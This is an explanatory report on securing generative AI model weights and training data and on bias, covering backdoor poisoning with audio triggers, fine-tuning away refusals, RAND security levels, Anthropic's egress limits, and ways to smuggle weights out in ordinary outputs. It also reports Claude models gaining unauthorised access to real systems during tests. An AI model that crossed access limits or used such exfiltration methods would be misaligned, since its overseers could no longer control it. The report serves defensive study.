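# Protecting model weights and training data, and limiting bias, as generative AI moves from text to speech and video

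## Weights, training data and how text, speech and video generators are built

A generative AI model produces new text, sound, images or video that resemble the examples its developers trained it on. It consists of an architecture, which is the fixed plan of calculations that turns an input into an output, and weights, which are the learned numbers used in those calculations. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them example by example until the model's outputs come close to the data. The trained weights hold what the model has learned and are stored in a file.

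The file that holds a model's weights can be small. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese text model in two sizes, with 8.6 billion and 32.1 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, these take up roughly 17 and 64 gigabytes. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a voice model with 886 million weights, which would take up under 2 gigabytes in the same format. It runs in real time on a smartphone. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimates that the biggest commercial models take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice.

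### What a copy gives its holder

Training a leading model takes data, engineering and a great deal of computing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains the weights skips all of that. According to RAND, they then need only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND priced that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that text models read and write).

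A copy also comes without most of its maker's safeguards. When a company serves a model over the internet, software on its own machines can screen requests and answers, keep logs and close abusive accounts. None of that software is in the weights file. Training can also teach a model to refuse certain requests, and this behaviour is copied with the weights. But whoever holds the file can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, calls this "fine-tuning circumvention". Makers who want to control how people use a model therefore have to limit who can read the file.

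### From raw data to a finished model

Development starts with collecting data, mostly by copying public web pages and media or by reusing collections that others have published. Developers then filter the data, which at this scale is almost entirely automated. To find web pages of educational value, Liu and colleagues had an existing language model rate 450,000 pages, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. Running the small model over all 24.5 billion pages in the collection took about a day and a half on 128 processors. Because no person could read even a thousandth of such a collection, a malicious page mostly has to get past an automatic score.

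Preparing video for training takes more steps. *VidaForge* (2026), an open toolkit for this work, standardises raw files, cuts them into single scenes, scores and selects the scenes, uses other models to write captions and labels, and packs the result for training. In one run, 200,000 source videos became 716,000 clips, and the filters rejected slightly more than half of them. Its developers then compared training sets under the same small budget. A model trained on a mixed pool that included rejected clips scored slightly higher on a standard video test than one that saw only the selected clips, twice each (60.64 against 59.74). These were very early models that could not yet make coherent video, so the gap is weak evidence about full-scale training. Still, it suggests developers may be tempted to filter less. It is hard to know how the leading companies filter, since their data pipelines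 "remain largely closed".

Pretraining consumes most of the data. A text model predicts each next token in a passage, and training adjusts its weights according to how wrong each prediction was. Liu and colleagues trained on about 12 trillion tokens this way, including a shorter middle stage aimed at question answering and longer documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open text model with a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens, drawn from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports a further 150 billion tokens in the same model family's middle stages and only 45 billion in the final ones, less than a hundredth of the pretraining mix.

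Those final stages turn a predictor of text into a usable product. Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller set of good examples. Preference tuning then moves it towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. In a common version, direct preference optimisation, developers take pairs of outputs for the same request and adjust the weights to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Clark and colleagues used it on their voice model with only 5,089 recordings. The model produced eleven readings of each text. Using a speech recogniser and a program that compares voices, they marked readings as failures if they were silent, ran on or garbled the words, and paired each failure with the successful reading that sounded most like the speaker.

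When training ends, the developer either publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or keeps them and sells access. The final weights are rarely the only version saved. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open text model whose developers released the weights from every major training stage, six in all. A company that publishes nothing usually saves intermediate versions too, and an early one may have most of the model's abilities but no training to refuse harmful requests.

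### How the three kinds of generator produce output

**Text.** A text model generates text one token at a time. It takes the request, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (196,608 in Liu and colleagues' model), picks one, appends it to the request and repeats.

**Voice cloning.** A voice-cloning model takes a text and a short recording of a person, and generates speech that reads the text in that person's voice. The usual design needs no further training on the speaker; *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) defines "zero-shot" speech synthesis this way. To turn sound into something like text, a component called a codec splits audio into short frames and replaces each with a few entries from a fixed codebook. Clark and colleagues' codec uses 15 frames a second and ten codes per frame, so one second of speech becomes 150 codes.

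From there the procedure resembles text generation. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) describes how a system named CosyVoice2 works. The model receives the transcript and sound codes of the reference recording, along with the new text, and generates sound codes for that text in the same voice. A second network, also guided by the reference, converts the new codes into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each pitch over time. A third network converts the spectrogram into sound.

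Clark and colleagues also offer a shortcut, in which a separate network reduces the reference recording to 192 numbers that describe the speaker. Clones made from these numbers scored 81.2 on a 100-point scale of similarity to the speaker, compared with 69.8 for clones made from the raw recording.

A few seconds of audio can be enough to clone a voice. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that likeness rose with the length of the reference up to about four seconds and then levelled off. For a Turkish system, *Alania-2* (2026) reports gains up to 20 or 30 seconds, beyond which the speech broke down. The two teams tested different systems, so the figures do not match exactly, but a voicemail greeting would often be long enough for either.

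**Video.** Most text-to-video systems are diffusion models: they turn random noise into a clip in many small steps, with the prompt as a guide. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BadVideo*, set out the training rule. Software first compresses a real clip into a smaller grid of numbers, $z_0$. It then mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

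Here $t$ counts the steps, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $t$ grows, so that early steps are nearly all clip and late steps nearly all noise. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the caption $c$ into numbers $\mathcal{T}(c)$. The main network, $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, has to guess the noise. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the average of

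$$\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t, \mathcal{T}(c), t\big) \right\|^2$$

To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and then decompresses the result. It uses the encoded prompt at every step, which is how the text guides what the clip shows.

Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes a current video generator that also produces sound. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a direction of travel from noise to clip. The larger model has 19 billion weights for pictures, 5 billion for audio and 5 billion for the links between the two, which keep lips and speech in sync. It makes five-second clips.

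A video generator typically combines models from several sources. The text encoders, video compressor and audio compressor in Kandinsky 6.0 are ready-made models, most of them from other organisations. *Moving Alphabet* (2026), a controlled study of video training data, describes frozen text encoders and a pretrained compressor as the standard design. Each borrowed model adds another weights file that someone could have altered.

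### Data that only speech and video models take in

Text corpora contain plenty of personal information, but a speech corpus is made up of recordings of people's voices. Clark and colleagues trained on 6.1 million hours of recordings, or nearly 700 years. To teach the model to clone voices, they needed two clips of the same speaker for each example. Their software therefore had to work out who was talking when, and it kept only the stretches on which two different methods agreed. The finished model takes in another person's voice every time someone uses it, and it runs the same way whether or not that person agreed.

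Video models learn from clips paired with captions. Web videos rarely come with a good description, so developers use other models to write one, and the captioning model's errors or tendencies pass into the training data. Faces are common in this data, appearing in about three quarters of the 7 million clips with sound that Kandinsky Lab put together. *Baton* (2026), another system for joint video and sound, takes some of its 1.5 million clips from the internet. It keeps clips with speech only if the lips match the words closely, which favours footage of people talking on camera. *Vidu S1* (2026), which generates characters in real time, adds safety checks and speaker separation before captioning.

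Media files are also large, and some dataset publishers provide a list of web links instead of the files. Each developer then downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time, which may differ from what the publisher saw.

### Theft, tampering and backdoors

Theft is a loss of secrecy, in which someone obtains weights or data that the owner meant to keep private. The original still works, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can reliably recall a copy once it has spread. Tampering is a loss of integrity, in which someone changes the data, the training process or the weights so that the model no longer does what its maker intended. Vassilev and colleagues classify the two separately, as privacy compromise and integrity violation, and RAND's study of weight security covers only theft. The defences also differ, since an open-weight model has no secret weights to protect, but its users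 still need to know that the file they downloaded is the one its maker published.

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples to alter what a model learns. Model poisoning means altering the weights directly, or offering a doctored model for others to build on. Poisoning can be used to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, called the trigger, is present.

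In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues built a backdoor into a model that listens to speech and reports things about the speaker, such as mood. They mixed a 220-millisecond typewriter click into about 7.5 percent of the training recordings and labelled those speakers "angry" whatever their real mood. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, and the click always came with "angry". The resulting model tends to report anger when it hears the click but behaves normally on ordinary recordings, so a test without the click won't reveal the backdoor. The equivalent attack on a video generator puts a trigger word in some training captions and alters the footage in the matching clips. How often such attacks work, and how much poisoned data they need, depends on the model and on the training stage the attacker can reach.

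### Bias, deepfakes and watermarks

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a model depicts or serves groups of people, whether or not anyone intended it. Most of it probably arises unintentionally from the training data. If nearly all the clips with "engineer" in the caption show men, a video model will learn to depict engineers as men. Filtering the data can also introduce bias, though less visibly. For their fine-tuning stage, Clark and colleagues kept only recordings on which three transcripts agreed almost perfectly. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but if automatic transcribers struggle with an accent, it also removes speakers with that accent.

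Developers also deliberately and openly shape how their models depict people and cultures. Kandinsky Lab added 1.2 million images and 530,000 video scenes chosen to represent Russian culture, so that its model would portray it well. An attacker can do the same in secret, using poisoned examples to tie a job, a product or a political party to one kind of face, either in every output or only after a trigger. Fortier and colleagues built a backdoor that made a model report a female speaker when it detected a click in the audio. Examining the output alone often won't show whether a skew is accidental or deliberate, because both leave the same sort of pattern in the weights.

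Auditors usually measure bias as either the difference $p_A - p_B$ or the ratio $p_A / p_B$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the rates at which something happens to groups A and B, such as the share of words that software transcribes incorrectly. If the error rates are 12 and 4 percent, the difference is 8 percentage points and the ratio is 3. If they are 52 and 44 percent, the difference is still 8 points, but the ratio is about 1.2. Gaps between rare events look large as ratios and small as differences, so either figure means little without the underlying rates. When measuring depiction, auditors must also choose whether to compare a model's output with equal shares or with the shares in the real population. A model that shows women as 30 percent of doctors may fail the first comparison and pass the second.

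A deepfake is synthetic or altered media that passes for a real recording of a person. A watermark is a signal built into generated media so that software can later recognise the media as generated. If a separate program adds the watermark after the model has finished, anyone who runs their own copy of the weights can skip that program.

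## How Anthropic guards its model weights

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. In May 2025 it published a fairly detailed account of how it protects them from theft, and it has added to those protections since. RAND's study of weight security provides a scale for judging them.

### RAND's attacks and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It used the interviews and the public record to compile a list of 38 "attack vectors", or ways a thief could get closer to a model's weights. Most are backed by real cases, and RAND included the rest only if most of the experts who commented thought them likely or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

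The 38 attack methods fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary digital break-ins: running unauthorised code on a company's machines, stealing someone's login, breaking the system that checks logins, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less protected copy of the file. A fifth is specific to AI and includes distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers. The other four are eavesdropping and other ways into closed networks, physical access to machines, attacks through suppliers, and the use of insiders through bribes, extortion or planted job candidates.

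Some attack routes are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in a media program that had had a fix available for more than two years. A thief needs only one route, so extra effort in one category does not make up for a gap in another.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Its experts scored each attack from 1 to 5 on how likely it would be to succeed in a single operation by each class against an average technology company with basic defences. Eight of the 38 attacks got the lowest score for the three weakest classes and a higher score only for state hackers. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about what states can do. RAND thinks the scores may well be too low, because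 most sophisticated intruders go unnoticed for years and the public never hears about most state operations.

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training | None specified |
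| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Fewer people with access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by more than one person | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; encryption of weights while in use | 4 |
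| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network; only internal or extremely reliable suppliers | 8 |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Some of its experts thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens to secure a model. Some thought it must, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

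### The controls of May 2025

Anthropic ties its protections to what a model can do. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needs a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. (ASL numbers do not correspond to RAND's SL numbers.) When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had this capability but could no longer rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

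Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two kinds of measures. Filters block dangerous requests and answers, and other measures protect the weights, because a stolen copy would run without the filters.

Anthropic planned its defences around six routes of attack. An intruder could get in through an employee's laptop or phone, a supplier's software, an office, or a server exposed to the internet. The other two routes come after entry, when the intruder expands limited access to reach the weights and then copies them out. The company says it added more than 100 controls against these routes, and it explains four of those controls in some detail.

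Anthropic uses two-party control to limit access to its model weights. An employee who needs them must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account still has to fool or recruit someone else. The control is weaker against two people working together, and it doesn't protect copies that can be reached another way.

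Software allowlisting protects company laptops by letting them run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic credits this and its monitoring software with blocking "less sophisticated malware", but a more skilled attacker can hijack a program already on the list.

Anthropic's change management rules cover the code that handles weights and security. Anyone who alters that code must sign the change cryptographically, certain changes need extra reviews, and a named team owns each critical part. These rules guard against a tampered tool entering the company's systems. Claude helps review routine changes so that the reviews don't slow work down. It probably catches mistakes that a tired human would miss, but this also gives a model some influence over the code meant to contain it. That influence matters more now that Anthropic lists its own models among the threats.

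The fourth control, an egress limit, caps how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold weights. Anthropic presents it as the only control designed specifically for weights, while the others follow practices common at security-conscious companies. It called the limits preliminary and hoped to lower them until even an intruder who had broken through most other defences could hardly copy a model out before somebody noticed. Setting the limits also helped the company understand its own systems, because it first had to find out what data was leaving them and why. Anthropic described the limits as a step towards cutting weights off from outside networks altogether, if that became necessary.

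The other measures are mostly standard practices applied thoroughly, including decoy systems that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. Cloud companies that run Anthropic's models have to match its controls. Security and related work occupied 5.2 percent of the staff, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range that the policy had anticipated.

Nearly all the evidence for these controls comes from Anthropic. Outside auditors examined an early design and suggested improvements, and Anthropic hires specialists to attack its systems, but the report gives no results from those exercises. It also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work. Outsiders cannot count the exceptions, and a rule with many of them may protect much less than its description implies.

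### How much time an egress limit buys

An egress limit works because weights take up a lot of space. If $S$ is the size of the file, $r$ the amount of data that can leave per day, and $k$ the factor by which a thief can compress the file first, then copying it out takes

$$T = \frac{S}{k\,r}$$

Anthropic has not published its caps, so the figures below are purely illustrative. They assume a cap of 10 GB a day.

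| Model | File size | Time to copy out, uncompressed | Time if compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large text model | 1 TB | 100 days | 25 days |
| Video model | 28 GB | about 3 days | 17 hours |
| Voice model | 3 GB | about 7 hours | under 2 hours |

The last column matters because a thief can often shrink the file. Developers commonly store weights in 4 bits instead of 16 so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, usually with a modest loss of quality. A thief can compress the weights further than a developer, who needs the compressed model to run fast and work well. The thief only needs a file good enough to rebuild a useful model, and can repair some of the damage with more training. The security team should therefore treat the time to steal the uncompressed file as the most it can hope for.

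Even 25 days gives defenders a reasonable chance of stopping the copying of the large text model, but the voice model might be fully copied before the next shift starts.

A lower cap on outgoing data would slow the theft of weights, but it would also limit how much output a company can send its customers, and audio and video files are large. At about four bytes per token, a 1 TB text model is the same size as 250 billion tokens of its output. A 3 GB voice model is the same size as roughly 100 hours of speech compressed to 64 kilobits per second, and a 28 GB video model is the same size as about 12 hours of footage at 5 megabits per second. To make stealing the voice model take 100 days, the company would have to set the cap at 30 MB a day, which would allow about one hour of speech for all customers together.

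Speech and video companies are worse off because their models are smaller and their ordinary traffic is larger. Each day, a popular video service sends out many times as much data as its weights contain.

This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about rate limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others said they are ineffective and would severely harm that work. Both views can be right, depending on the machine. Training clusters and storage systems serve no customers and have little reason to send data out, so a very low cap interferes little with their work. On servers that answer the public, a cap low enough to protect a small model would shut down the service, so a company has to rely more on controlling which people and programs can read the weight file.

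An egress limit slows a theft, but the delay helps only if somebody is watching. Intruders who go undiscovered for years could easily wait 100 days. The limit therefore needs an alarm for unusual traffic that can also catch a thief who stays just below the cap. Anthropic says its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use, but it gives no detection rates.

#### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

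An intruder who controls a server that answers customers could also hide pieces of the weights in the answers. In the crudest version, the server sends an accomplice files that look like video clips but contain weights. At 3 MB per file, a 3 GB model fits into 1,000 fake clips. Subtler versions hide data in the model's choice among suitable words, or in faint noise in a picture.

One countermeasure is to check a random sample of answers by producing them again on a second machine. A model given the same request and the same random numbers should produce nearly the same output, so a fake stands out. If the company rechecks a share $f$ of all answers and the thief needs $n$ fakes, the chance that every fake gets through is

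$$(1-f)^n$$

With $f$ at 1 percent and $n$ at 1,000, that is about 1 in 23,000. The check adds roughly 1 percent more computing and requires storing requests until it is done.

The calculation assumes that the intruder does not control the second machine and cannot predict which answers the company will check. The random numbers must also come from outside the suspect server, since a thief could otherwise hide data in the choice of numbers. Two chips rarely give identical results, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and a thief can hide some data within them. Stealing the weights this way takes many more answers, and therefore much more time. Images and sound can probably hide more data than text, because a viewer or listener will not notice tiny changes.

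An intruder on the server could also read the weights from its memory. Models have to be in memory to run, and ordinary encryption protects a file only in storage or in transit. Confidential computing uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the chip, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next big step for weight security, although in mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for everyday use. It may protect a small voice model better than any cap, because it does not depend on the size of the file.

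### Attackers the standard leaves out

Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can devise new kinds of attack.

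The standard also does not cover theft by some of the company's own staff. Anthropic calls an insider "basic" if they have no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process the weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it, is a "sophisticated" insider and out of scope, even a junior engineer. Anthropic therefore does not claim to be highly protected against the people best placed to copy the weights. Two-party control still applies to them, and leaving them out of scope does not mean that the company would ignore a theft by one of them.

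Another disagreement concerns people who work for Anthropic's cloud providers. A data centre technician may be able to touch a machine that processes weights but not have permission to read them. If physical access counts as access, the technician looks like a sophisticated insider, whom the standard doesn't cover. If Anthropic's insider categories apply only to its own employees, the technician is an outside attacker and the standard does apply. Anthropic requires cloud partners to run their own protections against insiders. This reduces the risk but doesn't settle whose promise covers it. The answer affects quite a lot of machines, since physical access to hardware is one of RAND's nine categories.

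RAND's SL3 includes insiders among the attackers a system must stop, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system that has reached only SL2. ASL-3 is meant to stop the crime syndicates and industrial spies of SL3 but not trusted employees, so its target falls between SL2 and SL3. It would take an outside inspection to tell whether Anthropic's actual defences meet or exceed that target.

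#### Should a company try to stop states?

Anthropic excluded states because it thought Claude Opus 4 would not add much to their ability to do harm, and it expected further testing to confirm this. This is reasonable for weapons of mass destruction, because a government with a weapons programme already has scientists and may have little use for a model that helps a biology graduate. The reasoning is much weaker if a state wants the model for something else, such as hacking or catching up in AI.

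People who oppose aiming at SL5 today can point to the disruption. Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would slow down research, restrict collaboration and change a company's culture. The benefit may also be short-lived. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of major Chinese ones. A single theft would then usually save a Chinese rival a year at most. And if even SL5 might fail against a determined state, a company could accept all this disruption and still have its model stolen.

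But a state that can steal once can probably steal again, and repeated thefts would let it keep up with each new model for a small fraction of the development cost. Some of the SL5 work, such as redesigning data centres, could also take years, so a company that waits until its models plainly need that protection will have it too late. RAND advises organisations in this position to start on the slow parts while they are still finishing the lower levels. That seems the better policy, since it postpones much of the daily burden on researchers while keeping state-proof security within reach. However, it requires a company to spend heavily on protection against an attack that it may never detect.

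### The company's own models as a threat

In early April 2026, less than a year after activating ASL-3, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. By then the company had a far more capable model, Mythos, which it thought would attract well-resourced attackers. Its staff were also running AI agents on a scale that its older methods of controlling and monitoring access could not handle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

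Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so a connection needs permission before any data can leave. This is stricter than a cap on transfer speed. Internal services must also prove their identity to each other before communicating. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This suggests that some accounts had kept standing access alongside the temporary, two-person permissions of 2025, although Anthropic does not say how many of them could reach weights.

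Anthropic also named two dangers that its 2025 list of attackers had not included: its own models breaking out of its systems, and outsiders using Claude or another model to break in. An agent working inside the company resembles an insider in some respects. It may hold a login, and it can write and run code and try thousands of approaches. Many of the controls described above assume that at least one party is human. A second employee who approves an agent's request, for instance, has to understand what the agent will do with the access, which is harder when it can carry out hundreds of steps in a few minutes.

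In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment had given the models internet access, so they did not have to break out, and Anthropic says its internal security therefore played no part. The incidents are weak evidence about whether a model could get weights out of a well-guarded cluster, but better evidence that models will sometimes cross a boundary to complete a task and that a company can leave access open without knowing it. Since developing an early version called Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its own models to look for flaws in the sealed environments where it trains and tests them.

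The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the code that lets a program use a model over the internet. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks without filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data, but for those two weeks the contractors could use a powerful model with some of its safeguards missing, which is part of what a thief would want from stolen weights. Protecting the weights file cannot prevent this kind of access, but Anthropic could at least revoke it.

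### A delay for the sake of security

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies need to "slow down enough to navigate" the current stage safely. He said the delay was mainly to allow time to protect the weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if security and safety had not improved enough by January.

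Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest list of the security steps. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. This protects its methods as well as its weights, which is harder because an engineer can remember a good idea after leaving. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards.

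Restricted clusters are a step towards the isolation that RAND lists under SL4. The size of that step depends on details Anthropic has not given, such as whether hardware or only software enforces the restrictions and how many people can still access the clusters.

Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, much of it written with Claude's help. This cuts off one of the six routes it identified in 2025, and SL5 calls for something similar. But popular outside software has usually had years of scrutiny from many users, and RAND warns companies with small security budgets that homemade security tools are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. Anthropic has a much larger budget, and AI can now find flaws far faster than in 2024. Whether new code written quickly is safer than long-established code will depend on how thoroughly the company tests it.

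Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI was typically finding issues on this scale across the industry. The total does not show how many of these flaws could have led a thief to the weights. There might have been a handful or hundreds. But it suggests that Anthropic, with fairly elaborate defences in 2025, still had a great many flaws, and that attackers with equally capable models could have looked for them.

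The delay is hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had already reported the delay on November 19, the day the company's shares began trading. It drew on the prospectus for investors, which presented the delay as something that could hold the company back against competitors. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there carries legal risk, and accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, which is probably right. But the date training starts is a poor measure of security, and an outside test of the new clusters would be much better evidence.

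### Legal duties

Two laws bear most directly on weight security. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, wrote an example framework for companies based mainly on the code's Safety and Security chapter. The code asks signatories to state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure the weights of unreleased models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for this law alongside its own policy, and worries that companies will submit one plan to regulators and follow another.

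Neither law sets a level of protection comparable to RAND's. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for new legislation, would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights, or any deliberate, malicious change to them, as a critical safety incident.

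## What happened after a stolen image model and a withdrawn voice model spread

Anthropic's controls aim to keep weights from getting out, but two other companies have had to deal with models that were already out. In October 2022, hackers stole the image generator of NovelAI, a small subscription service. Microsoft gave away a voice-cloning model called VibeVoice in August 2025 and withdrew it about ten days later. Other people kept both models in circulation.

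### The theft from NovelAI

Anlatan launched NovelAI in June 2021 as a story-writing tool. After the image generator Stable Diffusion became free to download in 2022, Anlatan trained it further on a large collection of anime-style pictures. It gave subscribers access to the new model on October 3, for $10 to $25 a month. Three days later, hackers attacked the company's server and published the model's weights and training code.

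*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) describes how the leaked NovelAI files spread through a shared "seed", a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so the owner has no central server to shut down. The model and tutorials for it quickly spread across Chinese social media. China had no image generator of its own then, and policy, language and payment barriers kept people there from using foreign ones, so the leak reached many people NovelAI had never served.

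Zhang and colleagues used the leak to measure how a free image generator affects artists. They collected about 197,000 orders from Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission drawings, and compared character drawings, which the leaked model could produce, with wallpapers, which it mostly couldn't. They report that after the leak the average price of character drawings fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent.

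Those three figures do not fit together. At 36 percent of the old price and 221 percent of the old orders, revenue would have fallen by a fifth. The mistake appears to come from reading changes in logarithms as percentages. Converted properly, they are

$$e^{-0.643}-1 \approx -47\%, \qquad e^{1.21}-1 \approx +235\%, \qquad e^{0.567}-1 \approx +76\%$$

for price, orders and revenue, which are consistent with each other. The study also compares only two markets, so anything else that raised demand for character drawings that autumn would look like an effect of the leak. Still, it is fairly good evidence that a stolen model can reach enough people within months to change prices in another country.

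Anlatan tried to limit the spread through copyright complaints. In a takedown notice of November 30, eight weeks after the theft, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a project that linked to the leaked files and contained some of the company's private backend code. The project's name advertised a version for graphics cards with little memory. Anlatan listed 23 of other users' copies of the project and said this was the second time it had caught the same person. A successful notice could remove the links and code from GitHub, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

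#### Merging a leaked model into others

Hobbyists often combine image models by averaging their weights. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of two models and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-a)\,\theta_1 + a\,\theta_2$$

Merging models usually works only if they share an architecture and a common ancestor. NovelAI's model shared both with the many free models that also descended from Stable Diffusion, so anyone could blend its drawing style into one of them. The merged file has no label showing what share came from which model, so the next person to merge it may not know it contains stolen weights.

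It is therefore hard to count the models that descend from the leak. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, one merged model's page had a discussion titled *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*. In it, the user ryuuusyutumodelleaked pointed to a complaint that Anlatan had sent Google on November 12, 2022, and suggested that the model might infringe copyright. The page's owner closed the discussion. An anonymous post is weak evidence that the model descends from the leak, but it illustrates that users who want to respect Anlatan's rights have no easy way to find out whether a model infringes them.

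Anlatan recovered by building a better model. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later generator based on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. A company that keeps improving its product loses less from a single theft, but the improvements don't help anyone harmed by the old model.

### VibeVoice's release and withdrawal

Microsoft released VibeVoice on August 25, 2025. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the model can produce up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. It clones each voice from an audio sample. A larger version followed a day later under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it.

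Microsoft's *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025) warns that the model could be misused for impersonation, fraud and disinformation, and advises against commercial use without further testing. According to the larger model's page, which survives in a re-uploaded copy, *VibeVoice*, the software added an audible notice that AI had generated the segment and a watermark that listeners could not hear, and Microsoft logged requests in scrambled form to detect patterns of abuse. Microsoft also banned cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent and using the model for live fakes on phone calls. It is unclear how much legal force these bans had, since the MIT licence places almost no limits on use.

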